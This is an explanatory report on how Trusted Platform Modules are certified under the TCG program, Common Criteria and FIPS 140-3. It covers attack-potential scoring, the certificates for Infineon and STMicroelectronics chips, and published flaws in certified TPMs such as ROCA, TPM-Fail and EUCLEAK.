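# Certification of Trusted Platform Modules: the TCG program, Common Criteria and FIPS 140

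## What a TPM does and who certifies it

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, or equivalent firmware inside a larger processor, that protects cryptographic keys and signs reports of the software a computer has started. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), a not-for-profit industry consortium, writes the specifications that TPM makers follow. Microsoft has required a TPM for Windows 11 since 2021. Even so, few applications use the device and few people know that their computer has one, as Pirker and Haas observed in *A Brief Reflection on Trusted Platform Module Support* (2024).

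A maker can seek three kinds of approval for a TPM. TCG keeps a public list of products that meet the rules of its program. National authorities, such as France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI, issue certificates under Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. The US and Canadian governments validate cryptographic modules against FIPS 140, a US federal standard. This arrangement could be a precedent for certifying governance features in AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models.

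### Keys, measurements and signed reports

A TPM generates random numbers, creates keys, computes hashes and makes digital signatures. Software on the computer can use a private key through the TPM but cannot read it. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, relies on this protection. It can have the TPM tie the key that unlocks a disk to a specific startup state, so the disk unlocks only if the startup process has not been modified.

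Each TPM also has an identity, the endorsement key, which is a key pair whose private half stays in the chip. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public half belongs to a genuine TPM of its make. The Infineon chips that BSI (2026) certified in February 2026 leave the distribution centre with one RSA endorsement key, two elliptic-curve endorsement keys and three endorsement certificates already installed.

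The reporting function starts with measurement. To measure a program is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the program changes. When a computer starts, each piece of software measures the next one before handing over control, and sends the result to the TPM. The TPM does not store a list of these results. It folds each one into a register, called a platform configuration register, by the rule

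new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. Software can add to a register in this way but cannot set it to a value of its choice, and the registers that record the startup return to their initial state only when the machine restarts. A malicious program that runs late in the process cannot erase the trace of its own loading.

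A remote party, such as a company server deciding whether to admit a laptop to the network, can then request attestation, a signed report that proves what software or configuration a device is running. The server sends a fresh random number, which the TPM signs together with the register values. The laptop returns the signature and a log of the individual measurements. The server verifies the signature, checks that applying the rule above to the log yields the signed values, and compares the logged measurements with those of software it accepts. The random number prevents the laptop from replaying an old report.

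The TPM usually signs these reports with a separate attestation key, which it creates itself. If it signed them with its permanent endorsement key, everyone who received a report could track the machine. To vouch for the attestation key, an authority encrypts a secret so that only a chip holding both keys can recover it.

This cryptography establishes that a particular key signed particular values, but not that the chip can be trusted. An attacker may be able to extract the key, the random number generator may be weak, or the firmware may handle the registers wrongly, and the server could still receive a report that looks perfectly valid. The endorsement certificate does not rule out these problems, since it comes from the company that made the chip. The server cannot inspect remote hardware, and even the laptop's owner can do little more than send commands and look at the answers. Outside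 evidence is therefore needed, and for a long time academic research supplied little of it. In *TPMScan*, Svenda, Dufka and colleagues (2024) still described a systematic study of TPMs and their cryptographic properties as missing.

Certifying the chip also does not certify the whole computer. The code that takes the first measurement is in the computer's firmware, outside the TPM, and BSI lists correct measurement among the things the surrounding platform must do.

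### Common Criteria in outline

Common Criteria uses specific terms to describe what a certificate covers. A protection profile is a reusable document that sets out the threats to one class of product and the security functions and depth of testing required of it. TCG wrote the profile for TPMs in personal computers. In a security target, the vendor states its claims for a single product, and the evaluators assess the product against them. The target of evaluation is the exact hardware, firmware and guidance that the certificate covers.

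Each certificate applies only to specific firmware builds. BSI's February certificate covers two Infineon models, the SLB9672 and SLB9673, with firmware v17.25.19774.00 and v27.25.19812.00. It does not cover the v17.24 and v27.24 firmware that BSI certified in 2024. On these chips, a standard command returns the firmware version and a status byte, which is 0x00 for certified firmware and 0x02 for uncertified firmware.

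The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, determines how closely evaluators examine a product. Each level is a package of requirements for the evidence a vendor must supply and the checks a laboratory must make on it. Infineon's product leaflet *Certified Trusted Platform Module* describes EAL4 as methodical design, testing and review, with checks on the product's life cycle. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the certificate adds named requirements to the package. For a TPM, the important addition is the level of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN. Level 4 means resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential, and level 5 to those with high attack potential. A higher EAL by itself mostly means more scrutiny of the same claims, so buyers need the AVA_VAN level to know how strong an attack the chip should withstand.

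Three parties take part in an evaluation. The vendor, or sometimes a distributor, applies for certification and supplies the product and its documentation. A licensed laboratory does the technical work. Besides testing the product from the outside, its evaluators study how the vendor built it and trace each security function into the design, which is why NATO's guidance on the standard contrasts this approach with black-box schemes. The certification body, which is a public authority in France and Germany, supervises the laboratory, reviews its findings and issues the certificate. For the two Infineon chips, the laboratory was TÜV Informationstechnik, which finished on 19 February 2026. BSI signed the certificate four days later.

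### The TCG program

TCG's program combines a Common Criteria certificate with a test of whether the chip behaves as the specifications require. Only TCG members can put a TPM through it as a matter of course; TCG invites non-members to write in. The Trusted Computing Group sets out the requirements for PC TPMs, and in practice a maker goes through these steps:

1. The member obtains TCG's automated compliance test suite and runs it on its own product, following a test plan that TCG has documented. According to Infineon's leaflet, the suite for the older TPM 1.2 contained more than 400 tests.
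2. The member submits the results. TCG's certification program manager compares them with the expected ones, as the Trusted Computing Group's *Certification* (2015) page explains. TCG does not verify that the member really ran the suite on the product in question.
3. The member shows a Common Criteria certificate at "EAL4+ Moderate", under the TCG protection profile for TPM 1.2 or TPM 2.0 as the case may be.
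4. TCG adds the product to its public list.

TCG may list a product as "In Progress" before it is certified, once the member has completed the compliance tests and the application and the Common Criteria testing organisation has given preliminary approval. Buyers therefore have to check a listed chip's status before assuming that it has a certificate.

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) states on its *TPM Certified Products* page that it "does not test products for conformance with published TCG specifications" and lists only products that their manufacturers have tested. The claim that a listed TPM follows the specification therefore depends largely on the manufacturer's word, and the independent evidence comes from the Common Criteria laboratory. The laboratory also tests functions, and in the Infineon case the evaluators repeated tests from the developer's set and ran at least one test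 on every security function. But the laboratory works from the security target, and it is not responsible for confirming that every command returns what TCG's specification prescribes.

A stricter arrangement would be possible, such as the one for storage devices, for which the Trusted Computing Group publishes a list of approved test houses, last updated in October 2026. But the group counts only one certified storage product on its 2026 certification page, compared with 10 for network communications and 85 TPMs.

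The 85 are products, not companies. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton have announced TCG-certified TPMs. Many more firms have some stake in the technology. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG TPM Vendor ID Registry* (2026) assigns identification numbers to more than two dozen, including AMD, Intel, Google, Huawei and Microsoft. These numbers only let software recognise the maker and do not imply certification.

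### How the program came about

Security evaluation of TPMs predates TCG's program. Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* lists two TPM profiles from July 2002, both at EAL3+ under the US scheme. TCG's predecessor, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, sponsored them. Infineon received an EAL3+ certificate for its first TPM in 2004. But nobody outside the manufacturers was checking whether chips from different makers followed the specification.

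Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and four colleagues argued in *TCG inside?* (2006) that application developers and users had no feasible way to verify a vendor's claim of compliance, and built a prototype test suite to check such claims. *Towards a New Framework for TPM Compliance Testing*, by Elhagari, Shanmugam and Manan (2014), describes the method. Sadeghi's team worked out which return code the specification required for each command in each state of the chip. They then sent the command with one parameter altered, such as a malformed structure or a value that made no sense in context, and compared the chip's response with the expected code. Many implementations failed. Elhagari and colleagues name chips from Infineon, Atmel and STMicroelectronics among those that departed from the specification and had security-related bugs.

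Even a wrong error code can help an attacker. *TCG Inside?* (Winandy, 2006), a note by one of the co-authors, explains that the deviations differ from model to model, so an attacker can use them to identify a machine's chip and then choose a suitable attack, such as guessing passwords from a dictionary. The test suite covered only part of the specification, so it could show that a chip was non-compliant but not that it was fully compliant.

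The specification was partly to blame. Pirker and Haas trace the certification program to the specification's ambiguous wording, and give the example of a Java software library for TPMs whose programmers had to write a special case for one vendor just to find out how many registers its chip had. The Trusted Computing Group (2009) launched the program on 21 April 2009 with the same two parts it has today, a third-party security evaluation under Common Criteria and compliance tests with TCG's tools. In the same announcement, an Infineon executive who was also a TCG director promised that Infineon would put its TPM through the program.

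At the end of that year, Infineon's SLB 9635 became the first chip to pass. Electronic Specifier's *Infineon’s TPM Security Chips Receive Global TCG and Common Criteria Certification*, which carries the company's announcement, adds that CESG, then the British government's information security authority, had separately examined the chip and found it suitable for data classified as RESTRICTED. STMicroelectronics followed with a certified TPM in 2012, according to the Trusted Computing Group (2012).

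The Trusted Computing Group (2015) extended its certification program to TPM 2.0, a redesign with new commands and data structures, on 22 October 2015. In that announcement, Nuvoton described itself as one of the leaders in developing the new program, and STMicroelectronics said it had helped define it. Firms that seek certification therefore helped set its terms. Their involvement brings in people who know how TPMs fail, but the makers also have an interest in tests that their own products can pass. The main check on that interest is the requirement of a certificate from a public authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Certifies Infineon TPM* reported that BSI had certified Infineon's OPTIGA chip as the first TPM 2.0 device to meet Common Criteria.

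In August 2026 TCG published requirements for TPMs that use post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. It also plans to certify chips that meet them, according to The Quantum Insider's *TCG Defines Requirements for PQC-Ready Trusted Platform Modules*.

### National bodies and the reach of their certificates

TCG leaves the security evaluation to Common Criteria, so how far a TPM listing can be trusted depends largely on the national certification bodies. BSI monitors every evaluation so that laboratories interpret the criteria and award ratings consistently. It requires certificate holders to report newly found vulnerabilities at once, and may revoke a certificate if an exploitable one is found. The Infineon certificate is valid for five years, until 22 February 2031, because attack methods improve. Neither BSI nor ANSSI presents its certificate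 as an endorsement. ANSSI warns in *Certification report EUCC-3090-2026-64* (2026), on an STMicroelectronics TPM, that certification does not guarantee a product free of exploitable vulnerabilities.

The European bodies have been moving from an older agreement, SOGIS, to a scheme under EU law. SOGIS commits its signatories to recognise each other's certificates up to EAL4 for products in general, and higher for some classes such as smart cards and similar devices. BSI issued its February certificate under SOGIS. ANSSI issued the STMicroelectronics certificate in July 2026 under the EUCC, the European Union's Common Criteria scheme. The European Commission set out the scheme's roles, rules and obligations in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 and later amended the rules, including those on certifying product series and maintaining certificates. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning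 (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), an entry in a Norwegian register of EU legislation, dates the amendment to 8 December 2025.

For a TPM maker, the procedure looks much the same under either regime. In one French certification, STMicroelectronics applied, a laboratory run by Thales and the French space agency CNES did the evaluation, and ANSSI reviewed the work and signed. The evaluators reused the results of a Dutch certification of the microcontroller on which the TPM firmware runs, so they did not have to evaluate the same hardware again.

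Outside Europe, the certificates are recognised at a lower level. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which took its present form in 2014, requires signatories to recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2, plus the requirements for fixing flaws after release (ALC_FLR). There is an exception for certificates that follow a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community develops and the arrangement's management committee endorses, but it does not cover the TPM certificates. BSI rated the Infineon chips at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.4, and ANSSI rated the STMicroelectronics chip at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, but under the arrangement both ratings count only as EAL2 with flaw remediation.

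This excludes the most valuable part of a TPM evaluation, because EAL2 on its own requires resistance only to attackers with basic attack potential, whereas TPM evaluations aim at moderate or high potential. The certification report and security target are public so that a foreign agency can read them and give weight to the assurance beyond EAL2, but it has no obligation to do so.

The United States has moved furthest from the EAL4 model. In January 2009 NIAP, which runs the US scheme, still recognised foreign certificates from EAL1 to EAL4. It stopped accepting evaluations based on assurance levels in 2013, according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a vendor's guide. The complaint was that each vendor chose which security requirements to claim, so two products at the same level could be hard to compare. This is less of a problem for TPMs, because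 TCG makes every applicant use the same protection profile, but the rule applies to them too. NIAP now requires exact conformance with a profile it has approved, as atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* notes. A company that wants the EAL4+ certificate TCG asks for therefore has to get it from another country's scheme.

A control in the US government's catalogue of security requirements, reproduced in SPARTA's *SA-4(7)*, directs agencies to limit purchases of commercial security products to those evaluated against a NIAP-approved profile, if one exists for that type of technology. If none exists and the product relies on cryptography to enforce its security policy, the cryptographic module needs FIPS 140 validation or approval from the National Security Agency. A TPM maker with American government customers therefore has reason to seek FIPS 140 validation as well as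 a European certificate. Nuvoton announced the first TPM with Common Criteria, FIPS 140 and TCG certification in October 2015, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *NPCT6xx Trusted Platform Module With Common Criteria, FIPS and TCG Certification* (2015).

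## How Common Criteria and FIPS 140 evaluate a TPM

A Common Criteria laboratory starts from a list of threats and assesses how much effort an attacker would need to carry them out. A FIPS 140 laboratory checks the chip's cryptography and design against a fixed set of requirements. A TPM can have both certificates, but they may apply to different firmware on the same chip.

### Threats and assurance in the protection profile

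The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) defines the threats considered in evaluating TPMs for personal computers. ANSSI certified the current version, 2.0, on 24 April 2026. The profile requires strict conformance, so a vendor's security target may add to it but may not leave anything out.

The profile lists 16 threats. Some concern access to the chip's functions. An attacker may guess a password with a dictionary, replay an earlier login, change the attributes that control how a key may be used, or read data that another user left in memory. Others concern defects, such as a chip that starts in an insecure state or generates keys incorrectly. Two threats involve the hardware. Under T.Hack_Physical, an attacker, who may be a hostile user, reads or alters protected data by physically interacting with the chip. Under T.Leak, an attacker exploits information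 that escapes while the chip is working, for example through electromagnetic emissions, power consumption or processing time.

Treating the user as a possible attacker matters for attestation because the person holding a laptop may want it to send the server an inaccurate report.

The profile links each threat to security objectives, and the objectives to functional requirements that evaluators can test. Both hardware threats lead to the objective O.Tamper_Resistance, which requires the chip to resist tampering and protect its contents against leakage. There are 21 objectives for the TPM and five for its surroundings. The profile's only formal assumption is that someone installs and configures the chip according to the guidance, but the five objectives for the surroundings require much more of other parties. For example, whoever issues certificates for the TPM's endorsement and attestation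 keys must follow trustworthy procedures, and the computer's developer must prevent untrusted programs from posing as privileged ones when they send commands.

The required depth of testing is EAL4 with three additions. TCG chose EAL4 because a maker can reach it with good commercial development practice and without much specialist knowledge. The additions are:

- ALC_FLR.2, under which the maker must accept reports of security flaws, track and correct them, and give users guidance on the fixes.
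- ALC_DVS.2, which concerns security at the sites where the maker designs and produces the chip. Stealing design information or interfering with production should take a combination of equipment, knowledge, skill and time.
- AVA_VAN.4, the level for moderate attack potential, under which the laboratory searches methodically for vulnerabilities.

Evaluators need the security architecture, the modular design and the implementation to search for vulnerabilities. EAL4 already requires the manufacturer to provide all three.

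Version 1.3 of the profile, from September 2021, did not require ALC_DVS.2, and its rule on handling flaws was the weaker ALC_FLR.1. Both versions require the same level of vulnerability analysis. Version 2.0 also adopts the 2022 edition of Common Criteria and drops the old SHA-1 hash function and one command for creating keys. It covers chips built to version 1.59 or 1.83 of TCG's library specification. Anonymous attestation, in which a TPM signs a report without revealing which TPM it is, remains optional.

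### Where the evaluation stops

The profile describes the TPM as a passive device that responds to commands from software on the computer. The TPM depends on the computer for accurate measurements. If an attacker replaces the first code that runs at startup, that code can send the TPM the measurements of healthy software and then load something else, and even a fully certified TPM would sign the false measurements.

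The profile divides a TPM's life into development, manufacturing, integration into a computer and operational use. The evaluation covers only the first two phases, ending with delivery to the computer maker. Evaluators do not check how the computer maker mounts the chip on the board or issues the platform certificate that ties a specific TPM to a specific computer.

A TPM's firmware can be upgraded after delivery, but only by an authorised role and only with authentic update data. The upgrade preserves the user's data and the secret seeds from which the chip derives its keys, so the TPM keeps its identity. The new firmware may not be certified, however. The Trusted Computing Group lets vendors decide whether to certify it, and requires only that users be able to find out which version is installed and whether it is certified. A server cannot determine this from the endorsement certificate,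 because the key in that certificate stays the same after the upgrade.

### Scoring an attack

Evaluators decide whether a chip meets an AVA_VAN level by assigning points to attacks. For TPMs, the EU scheme uses its smartcard rules, which ANSSI describes as more demanding than the default rules for products such as software. The smartcard rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The document's web page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists version 2 as the applicable version, with a final text dated 16 December 2025.

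Evaluators score each attack once for identification and once for exploitation, then add the two scores. Identification is the work of devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another chip. Under the rules, evaluators assume that a different attacker does this using a script from the first. In the main point scales below, the number before each slash is for identification and the number after it is for exploitation.

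| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5 |
| Access to samples | under 10 chips 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |

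Price is the main guide to the equipment category. Tools that cost up to €10,000 are standard, and those above €200,000 are bespoke.

The attack with the lowest total determines a chip's rating. On the smartcard scale, that total must be at least 25 points for the chip to count as resistant to attackers with moderate potential (AVA_VAN.4), and at least 31 for high potential (AVA_VAN.5). A chip with a total below 16 meets no level.

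Suppose an attacker wants to extract a signing key by recording a chip's power consumption. Devising the attack takes an expert (5 points) more than a month (5), with documents obtained under a non-disclosure agreement (2), a handful of chips (0) and specialised measuring equipment (3), so identification scores 15. With the resulting script, a proficient person (2) can repeat the attack in just under a week (4), using a few chips (0), specialised equipment (4) and no further inside knowledge (0). That adds 10 points, for a total of 25. If no easier attack exists, the chip just meets AVA_VAN.4 and fails AVA_VAN.5. If a better script cut the repeat attack to less than a day, the total would be 24 and the chip would also fail AVA_VAN.4.

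If identification reveals a master key common to all the chips, exploitation earns no points, because the script already contains the key. The attack in the example would then score only 15. Keeping the design secret does earn points, but only if the maker protects it. For sensitive and critical information, ENISA requires a site audit to confirm the protection, so ALC_DVS.2 directly affects the score.

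The totals are less exact than they look. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase instead of carrying it out, and they are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. The developer may challenge a score, and if the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides. Scores also fall over time, because tools become cheaper and the time spent inventing a technique no longer counts once the technique is established. A chip that passed AVA_VAN.5 a few years ago might not pass today, even if nobody has found a new flaw in it.

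EU Regulation 2025/2392 describes secure elements, a category that includes TPMs, as designed to offer at least AVA_VAN.4, which means resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

### The ST33KTPM2X under Common Criteria

STMicroelectronics had its ST33KTPM2X chip evaluated under Common Criteria against the new profile in 2026. The certificate, EUCC-3090-2026-64, covers firmware 9.528 on that chip and on the ST33KTPM2XSPI, a version with only one type of interface. The laboratory delivered its technical report on 27 May with a pass on every task, and ANSSI signed on 17 July.

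STMicroelectronics chose AVA_VAN.5, a higher level than the profile requires. The entry in the EU's public register, ENISA's *ST33KTPM2XSPI & ST33KTPM2X* (2026), shows level 4 in the AVA_VAN field but AVA_VAN.5 in the line below it. The certificate, ANSSI's *Certificat EUCC-3090-2026-64* (2026), and the certification report both give AVA_VAN.5.

The company also added two threats, TOE_Replacement and Bus_Spoofing, to the 16 in the profile. Judging by their names, they concern an attacker who replaces the chip or forges messages on the wires connecting it to the computer. Both attacks are at the limit of what a chip evaluation can cover, since the wires are part of the computer.

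The evaluation was a composite one, based on the Dutch certificate for the chip's microcontroller, the ST33K1M5. In a composite evaluation, the laboratory that evaluates the hardware writes a special report for the laboratory that evaluates the finished product. The second laboratory then checks that the firmware introduces no weakness, for instance by failing to switch on a hardware protection. According to ENISA, AVA_VAN.5 testing takes about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for a composite product. However, a flaw that the first laboratory missed in the microcontroller could affect every product built on it.

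A separate analysis of the chip's cryptography found departures from ANSSI's own rules and from the list of mechanisms that European authorities have agreed on. ANSSI does not name these departures in its public report. The evaluators took them into account in their vulnerability analysis and found nothing that an attacker of the targeted strength could exploit. ANSSI tells users to configure the chip according to the guidance so that it follows ANSSI's rules where possible. A buyer who reads only the rating, "EAL4+, AVA_VAN.5", would miss this instruction. The certificate is valid for five years, until 16 July 2031.

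### Levels and procedure in FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US standard, has four security levels. Level 1 requires approved cryptographic algorithms and production-grade components, but little physical protection. Level 2 also requires that tampering leave visible evidence and that operators authenticate themselves, at least by role. Level 3 requires stronger physical barriers and authentication of each operator's identity. Level 4 adds protection against physical penetration from any direction and against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

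A laboratory rates the module separately in areas such as interfaces, authentication, physical security, key management and self-tests. The overall level is the lowest rating in any applicable area, so a chip with strong physical protection can still be rated level 1.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Canada's Communications Security Establishment run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). A vendor hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the module and documentation. At this stage the vendor can have the product listed publicly as an implementation under test. NIST's *IUT list* (2025) calls this listing a marketing service and notes that the CMVP does not yet have detailed information about the module. When the laboratory submits its test report, the module moves to a list of modules in process. The CMVP then reviews the report and, if satisfied,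 issues a certificate. Separate programs test the individual algorithms and the source of randomness, and passing those tests alone does not make a product FIPS-validated.

NIST's *Validated Modules* says that a FIPS 140 certificate indicates conformance to the standard but does not cover the supply chain or the supplier's reliability, reputation or ownership. Common Criteria evaluators do examine the maker's development and production sites.

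Some TPM 2.0 products reached overall level 2 under FIPS 140-2. FIPS 140-3 added authentication requirements at that level that version 1.59 of the Trusted Computing Group's library specification could not satisfy, so *TCG FIPS 140-3 guidance for TPM 2.0* (2024) covered only level 1. A maker that followed the specification exactly would have dropped from level 2 to level 1 by moving to FIPS 140-3.

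### The ST33KTPM2X under FIPS 140-3

In the ST33KTPM2X's first validation under the new standard, for example, NIST's *Certificate #4737* (2024) gives the chip an overall level of 1, although its physical security is at level 3. The certificate covers firmware 9.257 and 9.258 on the two PC versions of the chip.

Certificate 4737 lists non-invasive security as "N/A". Non-invasive attacks recover keys from power consumption, emissions or timing without damaging the chip, and the validation provides no evidence of whether the chip resists them. Common Criteria evaluators must consider these attacks because the protection profile includes the threat T.Leak, but researchers have found side-channel flaws even in certified TPMs.

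NIST issued certificate 4737 as an interim validation, which lasts two years instead of the usual five. Its sunset date, when a module is due to move to NIST's historical list, was 24 July 2026. According to an STMicroelectronics product brief, the company added an optional mode to meet the level 2 authentication requirements. On 15 December 2025 it obtained a replacement, NIST's *Certificate #5109* (2025), at overall level 2. NIST lists that certificate as active.

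The new certificate covers firmware 9.512, not the 9.528 that ANSSI certified in July 2026. According to STMicroelectronics' *Trusted Platform Module ST33KTPM2X / ST33KTPM2XSPI FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2025), using the certificate requires a field upgrade to 9.512 for chips that shipped with firmware 9.256, 9.257 or 9.258, and the owner must switch the chip into level 2 mode with a command.

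Firmware 9.512 has its own Common Criteria certificate, valid from March 2025 to March 2030, according to ANSSI's *ST33KTPM2XSPI & ST33KTPM2X (TPM FIRMWARE 9.512)* (2025). The evaluation used version 1.3 of the protection profile and already included ALC_DVS.2 and AVA_VAN.5 (ANSSI, 2025), so this maker was ahead of the profile on site security.

| Certificate | Firmware | Rating | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
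| FIPS 140-3, no. 4737 | 9.257 and 9.258 | Overall level 1 | 24 July 2026 |
| Common Criteria, ANSSI-CC-2025/10 | 9.512 | EAL4+, AVA_VAN.5 | 7 March 2030 |
| FIPS 140-3, no. 5109 | 9.512 | Overall level 2 | 14 December 2030 |
| Common Criteria, EUCC-3090-2026-64 | 9.528 | EAL4+, AVA_VAN.5 | 16 July 2031 |

An organisation that needs both approvals therefore has to stay on 9.512 and accept an evaluation under the older profile. If it installs 9.528, it gains the newer Common Criteria certificate but no longer runs the configuration that NIST validated.

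A TPM's product name does not reliably indicate its certificate or security level. The name ST33KTPM2XSPI also appears on NIST's *Certificate #4702*, which is at overall level 1 and has a sunset date in June 2029. The automotive and industrial versions of the chip, the ST33KTPM2A and ST33KTPM2I, were on certificate 4737 with firmware 10.257. They now have NIST's *Certificate #5103* (2025), with the same ratings as certificate 5109: level 2 overall, level 3 for physical security and "N/A" for non-invasive security.

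A FIPS validation also depends on how the owner uses the chip, because it applies only in the approved mode of operation. The ST33KTPM2X leaves that mode if an operator calls a non-approved service, and software can query a two-bit indicator to find out which mode the chip is in. Anonymous attestation is one function the two systems treat differently. The protection profile offers an optional package for evaluating it, but the attestation algorithm is not on NIST's approved list.

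### The end of FIPS 140-2

The FIPS 140-2 certificates of older TPMs will move to NIST's historical list, but NIST will not revoke them. STMicroelectronics, in announcing its FIPS 140-3 validations, said that all FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to "expire" in September 2026. A revoked certificate is invalid and cannot be cited to show compliance. NIST tells federal agencies not to include a module on the historical list in new systems, but they may still buy it for existing ones. Each agency decides whether to keep using the module after assessing the risk of where and how it operates.

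## How certified TPMs have held up

Researchers have found flaws in certified TPMs from Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton, which together hold almost all TPM certificates. Most were in functions that the evaluations covered, and the researchers found them without access to the manufacturers' designs. Evaluation laboratories keep their own findings confidential, so the public record includes only the flaws they missed.

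### ROCA: weak RSA keys from Infineon chips

In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that a widely used Infineon software library generated weak RSA keys, a flaw known as ROCA. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two secret primes whose product appears in the public key. The library chose its primes from a small, structured set, most likely to save time. In a 512-bit key, for example, each 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness.

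An attacker could therefore compute the private key from the public key, without access to the chip. For a 2048-bit key, the usual length in TPMs, Nemec and colleagues estimated that this would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing, and half that on average.

The library was in identity cards, TPMs and other products with FIPS 140-2 validations and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+. It dated from 2012 at the latest, so the flaw went unnoticed for about five years. In a sample of 41 laptops, 10 had TPMs that produced weak keys.

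An attacker who recovered a TPM's attestation key could forge reports about the computer's software. The endorsement keys may not have been vulnerable. Svenda and colleagues later examined two from TPMs with affected firmware and did not find the ROCA pattern in either, which indicates that Infineon had generated them outside the chip.

The flaw was inside the evaluated boundary, since the protection profile lists incorrect key generation as a threat. The researchers worked out the structure from statistical patterns in a large number of keys, without the library's source or compiled code, and a laboratory could have done the same. But breaking the keys required a new extension of a known factoring method, so a laboratory that noticed the pattern might not have realised how serious it was.

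Nemec and colleagues partly blame secrecy. According to their paper, Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification, and attack scoring gives a product extra points if its design is hard to obtain. They argue that secrecy delays the discovery of flaws and so increases the number of vulnerable devices in use.

The researchers privately told Infineon about the flaw in early February 2017, and the company confirmed it and notified affected customers. Corrected TPM firmware, version 7.62, received its Common Criteria certificate within six months of that warning, which Svenda and colleagues describe as notably fast. Many smart cards could not be fixed because the library was in read-only memory.

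An Austrian company's incident notice about ROCA went to all EU members on 20 June 2017, but the Estonian government learned only in early September that its identity cards were affected, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023). The notice named two products built on a different Infineon chip, and readers could not easily tell that the Estonian cards used the same library. Using software that traces references between certificates, Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to them.

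### TPM-Fail: signing times that reveal keys

In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long TPMs from four makers took to produce signatures. If the time depends on secret values used in the calculation, an attacker who collects enough measurements may be able to recover the signing key. This weakness was exploitable in two products, STMicroelectronics' ST33TPHF2ESPI chip and Intel's firmware TPM, which runs on a small processor in Intel's chipsets.

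With administrator rights on the computer, the researchers recovered a key from the STMicroelectronics chip after about 40,000 signatures, which took 80 minutes to collect. Recovering a key from Intel's TPM took about 1,250 signatures and four minutes. They also recovered a key from an Intel TPM over a local network by timing about 45,000 connections to a VPN server.

Intel's TPM had no certificate. The STMicroelectronics chip had a FIPS 140-2 level 2 validation and a Common Criteria EAL4+ certificate, which ANSSI issued in 2018. The chip's flaw therefore went unnoticed for about a year after certification.

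This is the hardest of the known cases to excuse, because the protection profile explicitly required resistance to timing attacks. Cryptographers had known about these attacks since 1996, and programmers had established techniques for preventing them. Moghimi and colleagues wrote that this was the second time, after ROCA, that a Common Criteria evaluation had failed to provide the expected security. They recommended that evaluation keep evolving as new attacks appear.

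Both makers fixed the problem. The researchers told Intel about it on 1 February 2019. Intel traced it to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library and released new firmware on 12 November. The researchers told STMicroelectronics on 15 May, and on 12 September they confirmed that its corrected chip resisted their attacks. Their paper named one affected certificate, but Janovsky and colleagues later matched the vulnerable firmware versions to six certificates.

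### EUCLEAK: emissions from Infineon's elliptic-curve code

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, this time in its code for elliptic-curve signatures. The chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed information about the signing key. Roche, of the French security firm NinjaLab, demonstrated the attack on the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, and found the same weakness in an Infineon TPM.

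The flaw went undetected for 14 years and through 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. The article puts the cost of the attack equipment at €11,000. That is just above ENISA's current €10,000 limit for standard equipment.

An attacker needs physical access to the device, custom software and technical skill. NinjaLab therefore advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, since logging in without one would be riskier. Heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* reported that the flaw was rated medium, with a severity score of 4.9 out of 10. But the need for physical access protects attestation less, because the attacker may be the computer's own user.

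The EUCLEAK vulnerability was also inside the evaluated boundary. Leakage through emissions is a named threat in the TPM profile, and smart card laboratories specialise in measuring it. Infineon wrote a patch for the library, but to Roche's knowledge the patch had not passed a Common Criteria evaluation when he published. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had stopped using Infineon's library in firmware 5.7.

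### Flaws in TCG's reference code

TCG publishes reference code with its TPM specification, and makers can build their firmware on it, so an error in that code can spread to products from several companies.

Quarkslab, a French security company, found two such errors, which became public in February 2023. CVE-2023-1017 allowed a malformed command to make a TPM write two bytes past the end of a memory buffer, and CVE-2023-1018 allowed a read two bytes past the end. Both affected code dating from 2014. Lenovo warned that the first flaw affected some of its computers with Nuvoton TPMs. Several virtual TPMs, software TPMs for cloud and desktop virtual machines, were also vulnerable. TCG corrected the specification.

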